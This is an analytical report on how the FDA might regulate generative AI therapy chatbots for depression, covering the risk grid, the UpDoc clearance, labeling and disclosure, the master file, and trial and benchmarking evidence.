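The FDA does not say which functions are devices. Covington found that it also does not say what evidence it would expect for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to device Classes I, II and III. A company could therefore know exactly where its chatbot belongs on the grid and still not know whether it needs a clinical trial.

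### Placing a depression chatbot on the grid

The FDA has not published a level for therapy chatbots, but its levels fit some of the tasks a chatbot for major depression might perform. The levels assigned below are estimates based on the agency's other examples.

| Task | What the function does | Harm if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what depression is | Gives information | Usually limited |
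| Suggesting a walk or a call to a friend | Directs action | Usually limited |
| Advising on a change in medication | Directs action | Potentially severe |
| Deciding whether a user needs emergency help | Directs action | Severe |
| Holding the therapeutic conversation | Unclear | Unclear, and may build up over weeks |

The last task is the chatbot's purpose, but the grid fits it poorly. The grid suits software whose output leads to a decision, such as taking a dose or visiting a hospital. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a reply can help or harm without leading to a separate decision.

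Suppose a depressed user says they have stopped answering messages from friends, and the chatbot replies that withdrawing makes sense after such a hard year. This sympathy may reinforce withdrawal, one of the habits that keep depression going. Yet the reply seems to belong near the bottom of the activity axis, because it contains no instruction or false medical claim. A good therapist might also have sympathized, but then asked which friend would be easiest to answer.

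If the FDA treated such a reply as more directive than it looks because it is personal, nearly every reply would move up the axis, since nearly everything said in therapy is personal. The axis would then no longer separate safer replies from riskier ones. If the agency instead treated each reply as a dose of treatment given by the software without a clinician's approval, the whole conversation would be at the fully autonomous level, including "tell me more about that". The same chatbot could be on the second level or the fourth, depending on how a reviewer interprets the word "action".

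A prescription would not clearly settle whether the chatbot's use is supervised. A psychiatrist who prescribes the chatbot and checks a summary once a month is supervising the patient's care, but not the chatbot's replies. The FDA would have to decide how much oversight counts as supervision when a patient may use the chatbot at any hour.

The consequences axis has a similar problem because it depends on outputs being incorrect. A single insulin dose can be wrong, but a therapeutic reply rarely has one correct version, and the harm may come from a pattern across replies, such as weeks of reassurance while the patient gets worse or puts off seeing a clinician. Judging whole conversations would help, but a course of treatment includes many of them. It would probably make more sense to place the full course of treatment on the grid as one function, and to place crisis detection and medication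 advice separately.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed calculation

The FDA has already cleared at least one device in which patients talk with software about their treatment. UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes that the agency cleared on December 23, 2025, less than three months after receiving the submission. In June 2026 its maker announced it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* attributes the claim of being first to the company.

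A clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, it can change the dose by no more than 20 percent at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

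UpDoc went through 510(k) review, with an older insulin calculator called d-Nav as its predicate. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical trial. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's change control plan lets the company add languages, insulin products and new ways to enter data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

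Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* attributes the clearance to the fact that the language model handles the conversation but has no part in the dosing decision. The main remaining danger is that the model misunderstands the patient, for instance by recording a reading of 180 as 118. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that UpDoc did not need a De Novo classification because its design is narrow.

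It is less certain that the FDA regards UpDoc as a generative AI device. Both public summaries mention a "Conversation Service", but neither they nor the clearance letter mention a language model. Months after UpDoc's announcement, the health department also told MedTech Dive that no generative AI device had authorization. The department may count only devices in which generative AI performs the regulated function, which in UpDoc is the dose calculation. Alternatively, the product now on sale may differ from the version in the public file, a question Innolitics raised in June.

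UpDoc also shows that the grid has little influence on current decisions. The FDA lists insulin adjustment as an example of high-risk advice, yet UpDoc reached the market without a clinical trial, relying instead on an existing predicate and a fixed calculation. Reviewers using the grid might still accept that evidence because a clinician sets the rules, but the FDA has not said so.

A therapy company could copy part of this design. A language model could ask about mood and sleep, turn the answers into scores and pass them to a fixed program that selects an exercise written by psychologists. Such a product might be able to use an authorized app for depression as its predicate, but the language model would only handle intake for a scripted treatment. If the model conducts the therapy itself, there is no separate calculation to keep it away from, so UpDoc offers little help as a precedent.

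### What commenters said about the grid

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice varied widely. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the more detailed business responses. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supported the two axes but objected that neither companies nor reviewers could apply them consistently. It accepted the FDA's point about disclaimers but wanted the agency to explain what does make an output directive, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It is unclear where therapy falls on the axes, which supports that request.

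The Chamber also feared that a small difference in how products are classified could lead to a large difference in requirements, so companies would design their products around the category boundaries instead of the risks. It preferred requirements that increase gradually. Woebot's history suggests the concern is realistic.

The Chamber's argument about patients is weaker when applied to therapy. It urged the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it, and to ask instead what safeguards apply before an output affects a clinical decision. That test is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but a therapy chatbot would do badly on it because nobody reviews its replies before the patient reads them.

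Some patient advocates and ethicists want the FDA to look beyond the products the grid would cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considered commercial chatbots among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The FDA would apply the grid only to medical devices, so improving it would not address either concern.

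### Does the FDA have the power to do this?

The FDA has not said whether it has the authority to impose the proposed controls. Lenz thinks that the proposals for design and testing before sale fit existing processes, but that some of the controls after sale may need new authority. Current quality rules require a company to retest its device when it changes the design. A generative chatbot's performance can decline without any design change, for instance because users begin to talk to it differently, so requiring regular retesting might need a new legal basis.

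The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it lacked the power to enforce that monitoring, patients would bear the extra uncertainty without the protection meant to balance it. Lenz adds that the device center has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to carry them out.

Some lawyers object to the comparison with doctors on different grounds. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, they question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors and psychotherapists, so an FDA test of a chatbot's clinical competence could look like a federal license to practice. The objection does not seem strong enough to remove a depression chatbot from the FDA's control, because the Act defines a device by its intended purpose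 and makes no exception for tasks that a clinician used to perform. But FDA authorization might not settle whether a state would allow the chatbot to provide therapy.

The dispute predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that after the first advisory committee meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed told the FDA its existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its review pathways.

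Only Congress could give the FDA new powers. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. His plan, described in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, would not cover a chatbot that a company sells to consumers.

Formal guidance on generative AI could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue its main guidance until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one product at a time, authorizing the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had written them into law. MedTech Dive found that the FDA's "under construction" list for fiscal 2026 includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

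The FDA could therefore set binding rules when it authorizes the first generative therapy chatbot, before it issues any guidance. If the chatbot went through De Novo classification, the FDA could turn parts of the discussion paper into special controls without waiting for Congress. Under the Act, these controls can include performance standards and postmarket surveillance.

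## What would a therapy chatbot's maker have to disclose?

A company that sells a therapy chatbot as a medical device must supply labeling, which under US law includes the instructions and other material that accompany the product. Most authorizations also require a public summary of the supporting evidence. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the January draft guidance that the agency has apparently not finalized, gives detailed recommendations on what each document should disclose about AI to its particular audience.

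| Item | Who receives it | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Clinicians and patients, after FDA review | Yes, but the details about AI are mostly recommendations |
| Separate patient material | Patients and caregivers | Recommended |
| Description of the user interface | The FDA | Recommended |
| Technical description of the model | The FDA | Recommended |
| Model card | Users, and the public if it is in the summary | Optional |
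| Public summary | Anyone | Yes, for most authorizations |

### Labeling and patient material

The FDA recommends that a device's labeling say that it uses AI and explain how the AI serves the device's intended use. The company should also describe the model's inputs and outputs, how much the device does automatically, and the data used to develop and test it. Performance figures should include results for subgroups, such as men and women or different age groups, and confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each figure is.

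The company should list all known limitations, even those too mild for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. For a therapy chatbot, a similar limitation might be a trial with few participants over 65.

Much of this suits software that takes a measurement and returns a result. A user needs to know what a risk score of 0.7 means, but a chatbot replies in plain English, and the harder question is how far to trust the reply. The FDA seems to have recognized the problem. It released the draft with a request for comments on whether the recommendations were adequate for generative AI and what users should be told about a device, according to Jama Software's *FDA Issues Comprehensive Draft Guidance for Developers of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

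Requiring a prescription also makes it less clear who a chatbot's labeling is for. The law requires a prescription device to have directions that enable a licensed practitioner to use it safely, but the patient uses the chatbot alone at home, and the psychiatrist who prescribes it may never open it.

The FDA's draft guidance partly covers what patients should be told. It counts patients as users if they operate a device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. It recommends separate material for them, at a suitable reading level, that covers the device's uses, instructions, risks and limitations. A company that provides no such material should explain how patients will otherwise learn to use the device and decide whether they want it.

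### What the FDA would see

The user interface is everything a user sees, hears or touches, including the labeling. A company can show it to the FDA through screen images, a written description or a video, along with the usual sequence of steps and sample output. The agency wants important information to appear when people need it. For example, a crisis number is more useful on the screen when someone writes about suicide than in a manual.

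Most of a chatbot's interface is the conversation, and no set of samples can cover every conversation. Reviewers can approve a fixed notice that the user is talking to a program, but the model may later write something that contradicts it. For example, a lonely patient might ask whether the chatbot missed them, and it might reply that it has been thinking about them all day. The notice may still be at the top of the screen, but the reply is newer and more personal.

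The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a company could not rely on a warning to make up for poor crisis detection.

The technical description goes only to the FDA. It should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. If the company started with a model someone else trained, it should identify the training dataset and explain how it obtained the model. A startup that pays for access to a foundation model usually cannot meet either recommendation in full, because it has never seen the model's training data or full design.

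### Model cards and public summaries

A model card is a short, structured description of an AI model's purpose, performance, data and limits. The FDA's suggested card also gives the device's version and date, its known biases, the ways it can fail and how the company updates it. Companies may put the card in their labeling, the public summary or both. For digital versions, the agency recommends sections that readers can expand.

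The FDA filled in a sample card for an imaginary program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The accompanying summary illustrates the results using 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The program correctly identifies 168 of those 200 and wrongly flags 136 of the other 800.

A therapy chatbot's maker could describe crisis detection in the same way. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 conversations contain signs of suicidal intent, and that the chatbot flags 90 percent of those and, wrongly, 5 percent of the rest. It would catch 18, miss two and raise 49 false alarms. A clinician who read only "90 percent sensitivity" might not realize that nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The method would not work for the therapy itself, because most replies can't be counted as simply right or wrong.

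The FDA recommends that companies use the public summary to explain how the device uses AI for its intended purpose, what type of model it is, and how they will update it. It also recommends that they give the size and source of the training and test data, and compare the people in those data with the intended patients. Companies may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which for a chatbot could include much of what the foundation model's developer knows.

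Few patients are likely to find or understand these summaries. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which reports on an FDA workshop, acknowledges that much of the device information on the agency's website is written by or for manufacturers. It suggests adding graphics and plain-language summaries for everyone else.

A public summary can also omit the most important fact, which is what kind of software the patient is talking to. UpDoc's public documents, for example, don't mention a language model, so a patient who looked up the insulin app there could not find this out.

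### What the advisers wanted a therapy label to include

In November 2025 the advisory committee discussed labeling for its hypothetical depression chatbot, which clinicians would prescribe to adults aged 22 and older who were not in therapy, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The committee agreed that users should see a clear statement that the AI is not a human therapist. It also discussed including:

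- the intended use, the specific condition treated, the limits on use, and who can prescribe the device
- warnings about overuse
- information for a crisis
- how the company uses and protects personal data
- where the study data came from and how the company showed that the device works

Several members thought naming the foundation model could also help. Outside the label, the committee suggested automatic reminders of what the device is for and a one-tap button to connect patients to more support.

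These suggestions are closer to what a patient needs than the draft guidance is. Many of the draft's labeling items concern how a company built and tested the model, while the committee's list includes what to do in an emergency and when to stop using the product. But the summary does not define overuse, so the first company to write an overuse warning would have to choose a limit and justify it.

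### A label for an imaginary chatbot

The sample label below is for Marlow, an imaginary chatbot for the patients in the committee's scenario. The trial and all the figures are invented, and brackets mark information the company would still have to add.

| Item | Wording for the patient | Does the maker need the model's developer? |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Marlow is a computer program that uses AI to provide therapy for depression. It is not a human therapist, and nobody reads your messages as you write them. | No |
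| Who it is for | A licensed clinician can prescribe Marlow to adults aged 22 or older who have major depressive disorder and are not in therapy. | No |
| Limits | Marlow cannot diagnose you or advise you about medication. It can make false statements that sound convincing. | No |
| Overuse | Use Marlow for up to 30 minutes a day for 12 weeks. Call your clinician if you find it hard to stop or are seeing less of other people. | No |
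| Crisis | Marlow may not notice that you are in danger. If you might hurt yourself, press the red button, or call or text 988. | No |
| Evidence | In a 12-week trial, depression improved markedly in 90 of 200 people who used Marlow and 60 of 200 who used a comparison app. Few were over 65. | No |
| Your data | We keep your conversations for [period]. The AI model's developer keeps them for [period] and [does or does not] train its models on them. | **Yes**, for the second sentence |
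| AI model | Marlow runs on [model and version]. | **Perhaps**, for the exact version |
| Training | The developer trained the model on [sources], including [amount] of material about mental health. | **Yes** |
| Updates | The developer may change the model [how often]. We will tell you [how long] before each change. | **Yes** |

Marlow's maker could write the first six entries from its own design work and its trial. It could report the trial without knowing the training data, because the trial tested the finished chatbot. According to Covington, the FDA also wants companies to evaluate the finished chatbot.

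The entry on updates probably matters most to patients. If the developer replaced the model in week six of treatment, the results on the label would describe a chatbot the patient no longer used. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, such as through contracts or technical controls. Hall Render advises makers to review their contracts for version control, notice of updates and rights to audit the developer, but a small startup may have little power to negotiate these terms. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own servers and keep the version fixed, though it still might not know how the developer had trained the model.

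Even a cooperative developer could only partly complete the entry on training data. The FDA noted in a briefing on generative AI that the datasets are often so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. A developer could describe the main sources but might not know how many harmful conversations about suicide they contained.

### The proposed master file

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a way for reviewers to learn about a foundation model without making its developer publish trade secrets. The developer would submit a master file, a confidential record that the agency consults when it reviews other companies' products. With the developer's permission, a chatbot maker could refer to the file in its own submission. The FDA's reviewers could then read the file without the chatbot maker having to see it.

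Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a practice in drug regulation. A gel capsule maker may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies that buy its capsules, but the FDA needs to know the ingredients to assess the drug (Morrison Foerster, *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI*, 2026). The comparison works less well after authorization, because a foundation model may change much more often than a capsule.

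The master file could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, safeguards, known failures and results on health care tests. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates. According to Hall Render, the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges in the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Companies that make therapy devices are probably a tiny share of a large developer's customers. Filing would not give the developer marketing authorization, and a promise to announce updates could restrict how it runs its main business. Its lawyers might also worry that a list of supported health uses would help the FDA argue that the company intended the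 model for medical purposes.

Developers could still have commercial reasons to take part. One file could support submissions from many device companies, which would save repeated work. Innolitics, which advises device makers, thinks openness could set a developer apart from its competitors. But the option seems to have existed already. When Innolitics consulted the FDA about a foundation model in 2024, the agency suggested using the existing master file program, according to its minutes. Developers may therefore need a stronger reason to use it, such as faster reviews for their customers.

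A master file would help reviewers more than patients. The file would be confidential, so Marlow's maker could not copy its contents onto the label and might not know what they were. The label's entries on training and updates would stay blank unless the developer agreed to share that information with the maker and the public.

### How much companies disclose now

Public summaries of AI devices have often lacked basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023.

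| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Performance by subgroup, such as age or sex | 91.3% |
| Participants' demographic characteristics | 95.5% |

An outsider could check little about the studies from the published summaries. The companies may have given the FDA more than they published, so these figures do not show that the studies were missing or poor. Only three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes, the main thing a depression chatbot's label would need to report.

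Disclosure has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Lin and colleagues found that 19 percent of devices authorized from 2021 onward had an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 2.5 percent of earlier ones. Over the same period, the share with safety assessment results fell from 37 percent to 13 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Of those devices' summaries, 15.5 percent reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and for specificity, which is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.

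Both studies cover devices that the FDA authorized before it issued the draft guidance, so they cannot show whether the draft has changed what companies publish. A more recent census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, includes devices authorized through early December 2025. Its count of three may be too low, because it relied on automated searches for published studies, which can miss some. Even so, the census gives little reason to think that companies have begun to publish much more about how patients fare.

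These averages may not predict what a therapy company would disclose. About three-quarters of the devices that Lin and colleagues studied were for radiology, and nearly all had gone through 510(k) review rather than De Novo classification, the more likely route for the first generative therapy chatbot. The summaries for 11 of the 20 De Novo devices included results from a safety assessment, compared with 182 of 668 for 510(k) devices. The De Novo group is small, but based on this difference, the first therapy chatbot might have a fuller public record than later ones.

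### Does it help to tell users that they are talking to AI?

Some users might think a clinician is writing the replies, and a notice that they are talking to AI can correct that belief. It is less clear that a notice would change how much they rely on a chatbot or how attached they become, since someone can know that a companion is software and still stay up late talking to it. The committee worried that users would treat the chatbot as human and form unhealthy one-sided relationships with it, but the FDA summary cites no evidence that a notice would prevent this.

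In the draft, the FDA states that research has found that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. It does not name the studies. Greater willingness is useful if people are avoiding a device that would help them but a poor result if they already trust a chatbot too much, so a good label would make some people more willing to use the product and others less.

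In its draft, the FDA recommends that when a company relies on information to control a risk, it test whether users can find and apply that information. Asking patients whether Marlow is human would be too easy a test of an AI notice, since nearly everyone would probably answer correctly. The company could instead randomly assign patients to see the notice once, every session or never. It could then compare how often they followed bad advice, how long they spent in the app and whether they contacted their clinician when they got worse. Frequent notices might do harm, for instance if a patient in distress took one as a rejection and closed the app.

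### Chatbots outside the device rules

None of these recommendations would apply to a wellness app or general assistant that is not a medical device. The draft guidance covers submissions to the FDA, so a company with nothing to submit would have no labeling for the agency to review and no public summary. The master file would not apply to these products either, because the discussion paper covers only medical devices. Some state laws require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, but they do not require the rest of what the FDA recommends.

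A wellness company could still adopt most of the committee's list voluntarily without making its product a medical device. It could state that its chatbot is not a human therapist, give a crisis number, warn about overuse and explain what happens to the conversations.

Evidence is harder for a wellness company to disclose, because advertising a good trial in which its chatbot reduced the symptoms of depression could turn the product into a medical device. The company could safely say that it had not tested the chatbot as a treatment, but it has little commercial reason to do so. The device rules therefore discourage wellness companies from publishing the information that would best help users choose between products.

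The developer of a general assistant knows, at least broadly, how it trained the underlying model, and it decides when to change the model. It could therefore fill in much of what Marlow's maker had to leave blank, but the FDA's recommendations apply to it only if it offers the assistant for a medical purpose.

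## What evidence would show that a therapy chatbot is safe and works?

The FDA has not said how much evidence it would want for a generative therapy chatbot. The most detailed public advice comes from its advisory committee's November 2025 meeting, where the agency described a hypothetical product and then made it riskier in stages.

### A prescription chatbot and its riskier versions

The FDA (2025) asked the committee to consider an adult with major depressive disorder who has become tearful under growing stress. The patient keeps turning down therapy but will try software, so a clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The patient uses it alone at home.

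The committee thought such a product could bring help sooner, especially in rural areas, and track symptoms more consistently. It also saw serious risks. The chatbot might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice, repeat the same bias with thousands of patients or encourage people to depend on it. The committee wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing, because drug use and metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. The patient and clinician would also need a plan in case symptoms got worse.

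According to the FDA's minutes, the committee wanted companies to exclude as few patients as possible from their trials and to report how often the chatbot missed a safety problem. Testing would proceed in steps, beginning with clinicians overseeing the chatbot.

The FDA then asked what would change if the company expanded the product's use.

| Expanded use | Risks the committee raised | Evidence and safeguards it wanted |
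|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter sale to people already diagnosed with depression | Use by people it is not meant for; worsening symptoms, including self-harm | Mild depression only; evidence as strong as for supervised use; a check on the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
| Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Missed physical illness, other psychiatric disorders or suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or hand over when unsure |
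| Diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | Harder diagnosis; poorer communities getting bots while others see clinicians | A very high standard of evidence; several kinds of assessment; validated biomarkers; long-term research |
| Prescription use by people aged 21 and younger | Developing brains, uneven maturity, family conflict and too much screen time | Large pediatric trials run by specialists; a design for each age group; continuous clinician oversight |

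A trial of the prescription product would not show that the versions that diagnose patients are safe or effective, because clinicians would already have established that the trial's participants had depression. A chatbot that made the diagnosis itself might mistake bipolar disorder or a thyroid problem for depression and then deliver competent therapy for the wrong illness.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about over-the-counter sale. Diana Zuckerman, the critic of 510(k) review, opposed it for major depression because of the risks of suicide and self-treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth psychologist, warned against allowing only prescription products or only products for a single diagnosis, since many patients have several disorders at once. A prescription requirement protects people who have a clinician, like the patient in the FDA's scenario, but it may shut out people who turned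 to a chatbot because they could not find a clinician.

The same problem is worse for teenagers. The committee strongly disliked the idea of young people using such a device without a clinician, and Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted no young people to use autonomous therapy tools until trials had proved the tools in adults. But the FDA's meeting summary also mentions young people who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance. A prescription would probably not help a 15-year-old whose parents refuse to take them to a clinician.

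### Why the comparison group matters

Many people with depression improve during a trial whether or not the treatment works. They tend to enroll when they feel worse than usual, and some recover on their own. Others feel better because they expect to, or because they are getting attention. The FDA told its advisers that this placebo response is high in behavioral health studies, so companies typically run randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign people to the product or a comparison group, and the difference in results between the groups is the estimated effect.

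The estimated benefit of a chatbot depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. Suppose depression scores fall by 2 points among people on a waiting list, 5 among people using a sham app and 6 among people using the chatbot. The company could truthfully report a 4-point benefit over waiting, although the therapy itself accounted for only 1 of those points.

| Comparison group | What a better result for the chatbot would mean |
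|---|---|
| Waiting list | Using the chatbot is better than waiting, for whatever reason |
| Information or questionnaires only | The chatbot adds something to basic advice or regular check-ins |
| Sham app | The therapeutic content helps, beyond attention and expectation |
| General assistant | The specialized product is better than one people already have |
| Human therapy | The chatbot can do better than an established treatment |

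Comparing a product with a waiting list can make the product look more effective than it is. People on the list have no reason to expect improvement yet, and some may put off seeking other help because they know their turn is coming. The committee thought that waiting lists "may not be ideal" for these trials. John Torous, one of its members, raised the same concern about the studies behind a favorable review of digital tools for depression and anxiety. The review came from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such products for health plans and employers.

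Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list has some merit when patients would otherwise get no treatment, like the patient in the FDA's scenario. An insurer may only want to know whether offering the chatbot leaves such people better off. But the FDA also has to decide whether a company can claim that its therapy works, and this comparison can't show whether a relaxation app might have done just as well.

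A sham app should match the real one in everything except the therapy, including how it looks and how long people use it. This helps keep participants and researchers from knowing who got which product (blinding). Matching is difficult for a chatbot because warm conversation may be part of the treatment. A friendly sham that talks about hobbies could relieve loneliness and hide a real benefit, but participants would recognize a dull one as the sham. Researchers can at least ask participants at the end of the trial which product they think they used.

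Woebot Health avoided some of this difficulty by comparing two versions of its own chatbot. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 81 people used a version with generative elements and 79 used the scripted version, without knowing which they had. That design isolates what generative AI adds. But the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up, so it could provide little evidence about lasting benefits or harms that develop slowly.

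A general assistant is also a useful comparison, because people who want help from AI can already use one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. If a specialized chatbot does not reduce symptoms more than ChatGPT does, its maker would need to show another advantage, such as safer handling of crises.

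### What to measure, and for how long

Depression trials often use the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. One item covers thoughts of death or self-harm. The committee also wanted to know how patients function, for example whether they have gone back to work or started seeing friends again. It also matters who administers the questionnaire, because if the chatbot does, some users may give the answers they think they're supposed to give.

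Heavy use of a chatbot is poor evidence that it works. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared Limbic Care, a generative therapy app, with digital workbooks in 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. By the company's measures, people engaged with the app 2.4 times as much and for 3.8 times as long as with the workbooks, but after six weeks the app had been no more effective.

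The FDA judges a trial's length by the course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment. Depression often comes back, and dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. In a long trial, though, the foundation model may change before the results are ready. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that experts should monitor the chatbot's dialogue as its model evolves. She wanted a separate trial for any new therapeutic strategy that emerged.

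People who leave a trial early can distort its results. If 20 of 100 users quit because the chatbot made them feel worse, the other 80 may still show a large average improvement. Researchers should therefore include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis and try to find out why people left. They should also define adverse events in advance and ask the chatbot and comparison groups about them on the same schedule. Otherwise they may record more harm in the chatbot group only because the software detects more of it, or less harm because nobody asked those users about it.

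For a chatbot that works without a clinician, the committee suggested a trial showing that it performs as well as one with human involvement. In this kind of trial, called a noninferiority trial, the company must first decide how much worse a result it would still accept. Assuming that scores vary by a typical amount, a limit of 2 points on the PHQ-9 would require about 140 people in each group, while a limit of 1 point would require about 565. Because a smaller trial costs less, the company has a financial reason to choose a larger limit, and the FDA would have to judge whether patients could accept it too.

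### Testing a chatbot like a clinician

In August 2026, the FDA suggested assessing a device's competence in two phases, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares them to a doctor's board exams and supervised practice. In benchmarking, testers put the device through many prepared cases without involving patients. Clinical confirmation then takes place under conditions closer to real care.

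Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. A company would test those that suit its device's purpose and place on the FDA's risk grid. The examples below are possible tests for a depression chatbot and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | Possible test for a depression chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recognizing and escalating emergencies | Notices suicidal intent without sending every sad user to the hospital |
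| Staying within its role | Refuses to change a medication dose even when the user begs, but still answers harmless questions |
| Admitting uncertainty | Tells the user when experts disagree about a treatment |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines, including for pregnant patients |
| Gathering information | Asks about sleep, alcohol and past episodes before suggesting a cause |
| Working with numbers | Adds up a PHQ-9 score correctly |
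| Communication | Uses plain words and does not pressure the user |
| Reliability | Responds safely when a user rewords a message, or after a very long conversation |
| Performance across groups | Understands different dialects and levels of literacy |
| Acting through other software | Asks a person before canceling an appointment |

The company would set its methods and pass marks before testing. Graders should be independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer. The FDA would apply the same independence requirement to an AI grader, which companies may need because tens of thousands of replies are too many for people to read. Published tests are less useful because their answers may have been in the model's training data. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering letting qualified outside organizations keep the test sets or run parts of the assessment.

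In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used simulated users and clinical experts to examine how well a chatbot delivered behavioral activation, which helps people return to rewarding activities. Simulated users let researchers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. But a simulated teenager may explain their feelings more clearly, and give up less easily, than a real one.

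For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches, each more rigorous than the last:

1. Run the device on information collected from past patients.
2. Run it silently alongside real care, a method called shadow deployment, without letting its output affect anyone.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask independent clinicians to judge its output in real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomized trial.

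The FDA says it might not need a prospective study for every device. But Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) points out that the first two approaches are limited for therapy chatbots, because each reply affects what the patient writes next. Replaying an old conversation through a new chatbot therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone. The company expects that interactive devices will often need prospective studies with hundreds of people. It would also be odd for the FDA to require less evidence for a generative chatbot than for the scripted therapy apps that already need clinical trials.

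Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the tests device makers already perform. She finds the methods reasonable, but notes that the FDA has not explained how a company should set its pass marks when a device's output varies. The agency also has not said how many cases a company would need. Both gaps matter a great deal for the first element on the list.

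### Crisis recognition as an example

Most ways of reducing missed crises produce more false alarms, and most ways of reducing false alarms cause more missed crises. Limbic, a company whose AI therapy agent now treats some Medicare patients, has published results for the detector it uses to flag messages about suicide or abuse. According to Innolitics, the detector had an F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error and is 1 at best, of 0.69 on 2,626 messages, apparently including some that the company had used to tune it.

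An F1 score combines both kinds of error in one number between 0 and 1. It is the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of the correct alarms and half of all errors. Detectors with very different mixes of errors can therefore get the same score. The table shows three hypothetical detectors, each tested on a set that includes 100 dangerous messages.

| Detector | Dangerous messages caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
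|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 | 5 | 81 | 0.69 |
| Balanced | 69 | 31 | 31 | 0.69 |
| Reluctant | 54 | 46 | 3 | 0.69 |

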